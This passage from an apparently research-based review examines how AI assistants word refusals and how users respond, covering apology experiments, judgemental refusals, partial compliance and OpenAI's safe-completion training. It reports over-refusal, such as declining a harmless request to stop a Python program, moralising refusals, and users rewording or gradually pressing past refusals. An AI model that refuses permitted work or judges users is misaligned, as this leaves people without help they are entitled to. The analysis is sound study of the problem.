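Cox and colleagues cite research by Mott and others on how people think robots should respond to inappropriate requests. People generally preferred direct, formal replies to indirect, informal ones. This suggests wording refusals as a clear but courteous "no".

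#### Three kinds of apology

An apology is the most familiar way to soften a refusal. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of apology, having registered their plan for collecting and analysing the data in advance. The 162 participants read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake with a fictional user called Alice, and chose between two apologies at a time. In one conversation, the chatbot got the time of her restaurant booking wrong.

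- The rote apology was just "I'm sorry."
- The explanatory apology added that the chatbot had not accounted for the time zone.
- The empathic apology was "I'm so sorry", with an acknowledgement that the mix-up might have caused confusion and inconvenience.

Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall, followed by empathic ones and then rote ones, but the order depended on the chatbot's mistake. When the chatbot had invented an academic reference, participants had no clear preference. When it had suggested nursing or teaching to Alice because she was a woman, they preferred the empathic apology, and the explanatory apology, which mentioned stereotypes in the training data, did no better than the rote one.

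People's reasons help explain this. About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation, but 12% of those who rejected one thought it made excuses or shifted the blame. People who rejected empathic apologies sometimes found them insincere or patronising. Most of those who chose a rote apology liked that it was short.

The career advice case most resembles an ethical refusal of a harmless request, because in both the assistant has assumed something unflattering or unfair about the user. If the comparison holds, a programmer accused of wanting to hurt a snake would not take much comfort in hearing that a safety filter was triggered by the word "kill", and might prefer the assistant to acknowledge that it had misjudged them.

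However, every apology in the study came with a correction, and Alice thanked the chatbot each time. Apologies for refusals usually come without a correction, so the experiment can't show whether they would help. The chat logs can't show this either, because assistants often apologise to users who are already annoyed.

The question has also become less relevant to some assistants. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, the figure had fallen to between 0% and 4%.

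#### Refusals that judge the user

A refusal can include both an apology and a moral judgement. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed how chatbots word their refusals of "unsafe" requests. The refusals tended to begin apologetically and then raise the stakes in the relationship with the user.

Li and colleagues found that newer models often still express judgement when they refuse but no longer apologise. About 90% of the refusals they studied were explicit, and none contained a hedge. Many described the request as wrong or recommended a morally better course of action. Even when the prompt concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals expressed disapproval, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude.

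Some refusals combine concern with an accusation. When asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were thinking about harming others. Li and colleagues counted this as empathy but noted that it also treats the user as disturbed. A crime novelist might find this more insulting than a plain refusal.

Neither Zappavigna nor Li and colleagues measured how users react to moral judgement. The low win rate of ethical refusals is consistent with people resenting such judgement, but Pasch's category includes every refusal on grounds of safety, legality or appropriateness, whether or not it judges the user. Finding out how much the judgement matters would take an experiment, for instance one in which people receive either "I can't help with that because it might be dangerous" or "I can't help with that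 because it would be wrong of you", with everything else the same.

### From ratings to the next message

Most of these participants didn't need an answer. Zheng and colleagues gave people a motive to imagine, Nahar and colleagues gave them a list of questions, and Ashktorab and colleagues had them read about Alice. Someone who doesn't need to stop a process can calmly judge a refusal on its tone and reasons. A programmer who is about to lose an hour's work may care only about the missing command, so the experiments could overestimate the benefit of good wording. They could also underestimate it, because a refusal can feel like a slight only to someone who made the request themselves.

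The voters on Chatbot Arena had written their own prompts, but their votes record which of two replies they preferred, not what they would have written next. Outside such a comparison, the user sees only the refusal and must decide what to do about it. Ratings don't record this decision either, since two programmers could both give a refusal the lowest possible rating before one rewords the question and the other leaves. A third might rate a redirection highly, follow the suggestion to a website and never return to the conversation.

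Refusals also seem to affect ratings more than behaviour. Ethical refusals almost never beat an ordinary answer in a vote. Yet in Kireyev's main results from the chat logs, refusals lowered re-engagement by at most about 17 percentage points. The drop was limited partly because most users would have stopped after one message anyway. A poor rating is therefore weak evidence that a refusal will make a user leave.

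Zheng and colleagues asked people how willing they would be to use the assistant again, which is the closest any of these experiments came to measuring behaviour. People were more willing after partial compliance than after a bare refusal. Nahar and colleagues included a similar question in their overall rating of the assistant, which refusals did not lower on average. Zheng's participants answered after each reply, while Nahar's answered once at the end, after at least 14 ordinary replies. A regular user deciding whether to come back is probably more like Nahar's participants.

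For expectancy violations theory, the ratings are mainly evidence about violation valence, since a bare refusal seems worse to people than one with a reason. None of these experiments tested whether wording affects people who valued the assistant beforehand differently from people who did not.

#### Whether partial compliance wins acceptance

The high ratings for partial compliance have at least three possible explanations. People may accept the boundary more readily when the assistant states it tactfully. They may like the information, since a partial answer gives them some of what they asked for. Or they may not notice that the assistant has withheld anything.

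Only the first of these would mean that people had accepted a refusal. The ratings can't rule out the third, because Zheng and colleagues' partial answers didn't state a refusal. Comparing them with the redirections doesn't rule it out either, because the two differ both in whether they state the refusal and in how much they offer on the original subject.

The ethical disclaimers in Pasch's study offer a little evidence that openness need not spoil a helpful reply. These replies stated a concern but still attempted the task, and won 27% of votes against ordinary answers, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. But many of them may have withheld nothing, so the result shows that people tolerate a caveat without showing whether they tolerate an incomplete answer.

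A fairer test would give two groups the same partial answer and add one sentence for the second group, such as "I've left out the exact command." If ratings fell sharply in the second group, much of the advantage would depend on people not noticing the omission. If ratings stayed about the same, researchers would still need to test whether people stopped asking for the command.

The programmer would almost certainly keep asking. After reading that operating systems have ways to close a frozen program, they would naturally reply, "Which command does that?" That message could be friendly and still be a second attempt at the same request. Partial compliance here would have improved the programmer's mood and given them better words for asking again, but it would not have persuaded them to accept the refusal.

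## Design choices beyond the wording

The programmer with the frozen Python process still needs the command, however tactful a partial answer is. Developers can change more than the wording of a refusal, and the table lists their other choices in the order a user would meet them. Behavioural evidence records what people did, ratings record what they thought of a reply, and proposals are untested recommendations from users, clinicians or developers.

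| When it acts | Design choice | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | Tell users what the assistant will not do | Ratings, from customer service |
| At the refusal | Ask what the user means before declining | Proposal |
| At the refusal | Train the model to judge its answer instead of the request | Ratings |
| After the refusal | Keep to the same boundary when the user asks again | Behaviour, but indirect |
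| After the refusal | Offer a next step that the user can take | Ratings and proposals |
| After the refusal | Change how the assistant talks to hostile users | Behaviour, but indirect |
| After the refusal | End abusive conversations | Proposal |

### Telling users in advance

Users who know that an assistant won't diagnose illnesses may still dislike the refusal, but it won't surprise them. The people Tang and colleagues interviewed about mental health support wanted assistants to state their limits before a conversation became personal. One user asked for something close to informed consent, in which the assistant explains what it can and can't do. A clinician compared this with her duty to tell every patient that she must act if she thinks they are about to kill themselves. Another clinician wanted the assistant to list signs that it was no longer helping, like the side effects on a medicine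 label.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave.

The closest test is the camera experiment, in which angry customers gave a humanlike bot lower ratings unless they had been warned not to expect too much. But that bot failed to solve a problem rather than refusing a request.

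Interaction adaptation theory predicts that warning users in advance will help less than expectancy violations theory predicts, because a warned user still needs and wants the answer. The student histories slightly support this prediction, since refusals classed as expected did no less damage than surprising errors.

Advance notice also can't cover most over-refusals. A developer can announce that an assistant won't explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but wouldn't announce that it may refuse to help stop a Python program, because a developer who knew about that mistake would try to correct it.

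To test notice properly, researchers would have to show it to a random half of users and follow everyone in both groups, including those who then decide not to ask. If they looked only at refused users, the group that had seen the notice would consist of people determined enough to ask anyway.

### Asking before declining

Several of the refusals in the interviews began with a misunderstanding, and users wanted the assistant to check what they meant before refusing. The man who had mentioned that alcohol now tires him suggested a reply such as "It seems like you're saying x. Am I right?" He thought this would feel less impersonal than being told to see a doctor.

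A clinician made a similar point about someone who had asked a chatbot where to find methamphetamine. She understood why the chatbot would disengage, but she would have asked why the person wanted the drug. Perhaps a landlord had offered to accept it instead of rent, in which case the person's problem was housing.

It is safer for an assistant to ask what a user means than why they want something. "Do you mean a program written in Python?" would clear up the programmer's request, and a false answer wouldn't help anyone get anything dangerous. But if the assistant asks why someone wants to make a poison, a person with bad intentions can claim to be writing a novel. The man who had mentioned alcohol accepted that developers must guard against such people, although he thought most users were only looking for help.

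One clinician said she asks patients who mention suicide whether they have a plan, have the means and have tried before, and that her concern rises with each yes. An assistant could also use several levels of response rather than two, though it would have to collect very private information to do so.

OpenAI's guidance already includes a version of this idea. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the October 2026 version tells the model to seek clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives. That instruction covers requests in general and comes with no evidence of how refused users react.

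### Judging the answer instead of the request

Traditional safety training teaches a model to either answer or refuse each request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about lighting a firework mixture from a distance. One read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The other asked more bluntly how to light the mixture, and o3 replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A user who got the refusal could have obtained all the details by rewording the request.

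OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a different method, safe completions, which judges whether the reply is safe. It has two stages:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy. It reasons about the policy and then gives a full answer, a general answer without operational details, or a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. Another model filters out unsafe examples. The developers train on the rest with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to apply it from memory.
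2. The model writes further replies and receives a reward for each. One scorer rates the reply's safety, *s*, from 0 to 1, and another rates its helpfulness, *h*, from 0 to 1. The reward is *h* × *s*.

The table applies the formula to a dangerous request, with invented scores.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
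| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Because the scores are multiplied, an unsafe reply receives no reward however helpful it is, and a safe reply receives little unless it also helps. The helpfulness score counts clear reasons and relevant alternatives as well as the completed task. A full answer to the Python question is safe and would receive the highest reward, so refusing would bring no advantage.

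The user's intention still matters in some cases. If someone says they want to blow up a building, then under OpenAI's policy the model should withhold even general information that it could give others.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. They had a model grade replies to about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. In the matched pair, safe completions raised helpfulness on malicious requests by more than one point on a 1-to-4 scale. The scale favours safe completions because it gives a bare refusal a 1 and a refusal with suitable alternatives up to a 3.

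Human reviewers provide a better check. They compared pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's safety policy, so they mostly did not know where the company draws its boundaries.

| Model and training | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
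| GPT-5 Thinking, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The matched pair is the stronger evidence for the method, because GPT-5 also differs from o3 in other ways. But like the other ratings, the reviewers' judgements don't show what a refused user does next. The public chat logs can't fill this gap because they end before GPT-5's release.

GPT-5's reply to the fireworks request also differs from the partial answers that people rated highly in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Those answers hid what they left out, whereas GPT-5 stated that it would not give the details. It then suggested the manufacturers' data sheets and offered to write a list of questions for a supplier. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method with a similar aim, which keeps the refusal but steers the reply towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

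### What the companies publish

OpenAI changed the refusal style in its Model Spec to safe completion in September 2025. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to follow instructions except in categories "that require refusal or safe completion". The current version, dated 29 October 2026, organises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that it also drops most rules about style. Older advice on how a refusal should sound may therefore no longer apply, although Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

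Anthropic guides Claude with a constitution, which Mowshowitz describes as placing more emphasis on character and virtue and less on rules of action. Yuan and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which states a preference for replies to borderline requests that both comply with policy and are more helpful. The two companies therefore share an aim, though Anthropic did not explicitly train for the same combination of scores.

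Models don't always follow their makers' guidance. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. But OpenAI's models did better at avoiding judgemental refusals. Both companies have since replaced these models, and an audit of compliance can't show whether users accept a refusal that follows the rules.

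### Holding the boundary and offering a next step

A refused user learns from what happens on the next attempt. In chat logs, repeating a refused story prompt often works. Even if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

Refusing consistently should therefore reduce repeated requests, but it would also leave people the assistant refused by mistake, such as the programmer, without help. A sensible rule would be to reconsider when the user adds relevant information, such as the fact that Python is a programming language, but not just because they ask again. Tang and colleagues note that current refusal designs give little guidance on what to do when users push back.

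The next step an assistant offers must also be one the user can take. The man whose remark about alcohol led to a referral already knew he could see a doctor, and felt the assistant was "infantilizing" him. The woman with a disability said suggestions to take a walk outside could cause more distress.

Users and clinicians proposed several alternatives. An assistant could look up services near the user. It could also ask which of two crisis services they would prefer, because making a choice reminds people that they have some control. Later, it could ask whom they had contacted. The woman with a disability suggested a "listening mode", in which she could keep writing while the assistant stopped replying in its usual voice.

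Legal requirements may push developers towards standard referrals instead. California's SB 243 requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis hotlines. Tang and colleagues warn that such rules may favour replies that are easy to defend legally over replies that suit the user.

People in the experiments on wording rated redirections above bare refusals, but none of them had to follow one. A useful next step for the programmer would be a link to the manual page for stopping a process, rather than general reading about Python.

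### Talking to hostile users

In *Taming toxic talk*, a field experiment with seven Reddit communities, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recorded how people spoke to chatbots that raised an unwelcome subject. They invited people to talk with a chatbot if moderators had removed their comments and software had rated those comments as toxic. The 893 who agreed included a control group that had no conversation.

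In the first wave, many participants became defensive and found the chatbots condescending. The researchers then changed the approach for a second wave of new participants.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | To discuss the removed comment | To discuss how they interact on Reddit |
| Opening question | Why they had written the comment | What makes online conversations productive, or what they had done online that they were not proud of |
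| Chatbot's approach | Explained why the comment was inappropriate | Spoke more casually and encouraged reflection |
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Hostile conversations | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

The new approach may have reduced hostility, but the milder invitation also attracted a smaller share of people. If everyone who accepted it would also have accepted the blunter one, and 11% of them would have been hostile either way, then about 44% of the people who accepted only the blunter invitation would have to be hostile to explain the whole difference. That rate is high, but not impossible among people answering a message about a comment that moderators had removed. The researchers also switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a better model, during the experiment.

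The study is only indirect evidence about refusals because the chatbots didn't refuse anything. Participants had not asked for help, and some were angry with the moderators. "Hostility" also included dismissive remarks and attempts to jailbreak the chatbot. The study is most relevant to refusals that accuse the user, since asking people to account for a particular offence seems to provoke them more than a general question does.

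Despite the calmer conversations, participants who had talked with a chatbot showed no significant change in toxic behaviour compared with the control group in the four weeks after their comments were removed. Similarly, a user whose request is refused might reply politely but keep looking for the same material elsewhere.

The chatbots in this study stayed calm when people insulted them, which sometimes improved the conversation. An assistant could instead end the conversation, and in 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to do so in extreme cases of persistent abuse. The user may see this as a second, more serious rejection. Ending the conversation would also reduce the number of hostile messages in it simply because the user could send no more, so a fair test would also count hostility in the same user's later conversations.

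### Why continued use is a poor measure

Providers want refused users to stay, but an assistant can keep them by giving in. Suppose 100 people ask for something an assistant should withhold. One assistant declines every time, and 15 people write again. Another declines twice and then supplies the details, and 40 people write again. The second assistant has higher re-engagement, but it has taught its users to keep pushing after a refusal.

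Training on users' reactions can produce the same result, as shown by the reward model that scored improper answers above proper refusals. Safe completions reduce this risk because the safety score cancels the reward for a dangerous answer. The method also seems to limit the harm when a model does answer unsafely. Yuan and colleagues tested models on 620 prompts related to biological risks and found that 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But they also describe users who begin with a legitimate-sounding discussion and gradually press for materials and quantities, so a long, friendly conversation may be an attempt to get dangerous details.

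A clarifying question complicates the count in another way, because it invites a reply. Asking one before every refusal would probably raise re-engagement even if no more users accepted the refusal.

Better evidence of acceptance would be that the assistant kept withholding the details and the user stopped seeking them in any conversation but still came back for other tasks. Researchers would also have to judge whether the original request warranted refusal. If the programmer explains what Python is and the assistant then supplies the command, the assistant was right to reverse its refusal.
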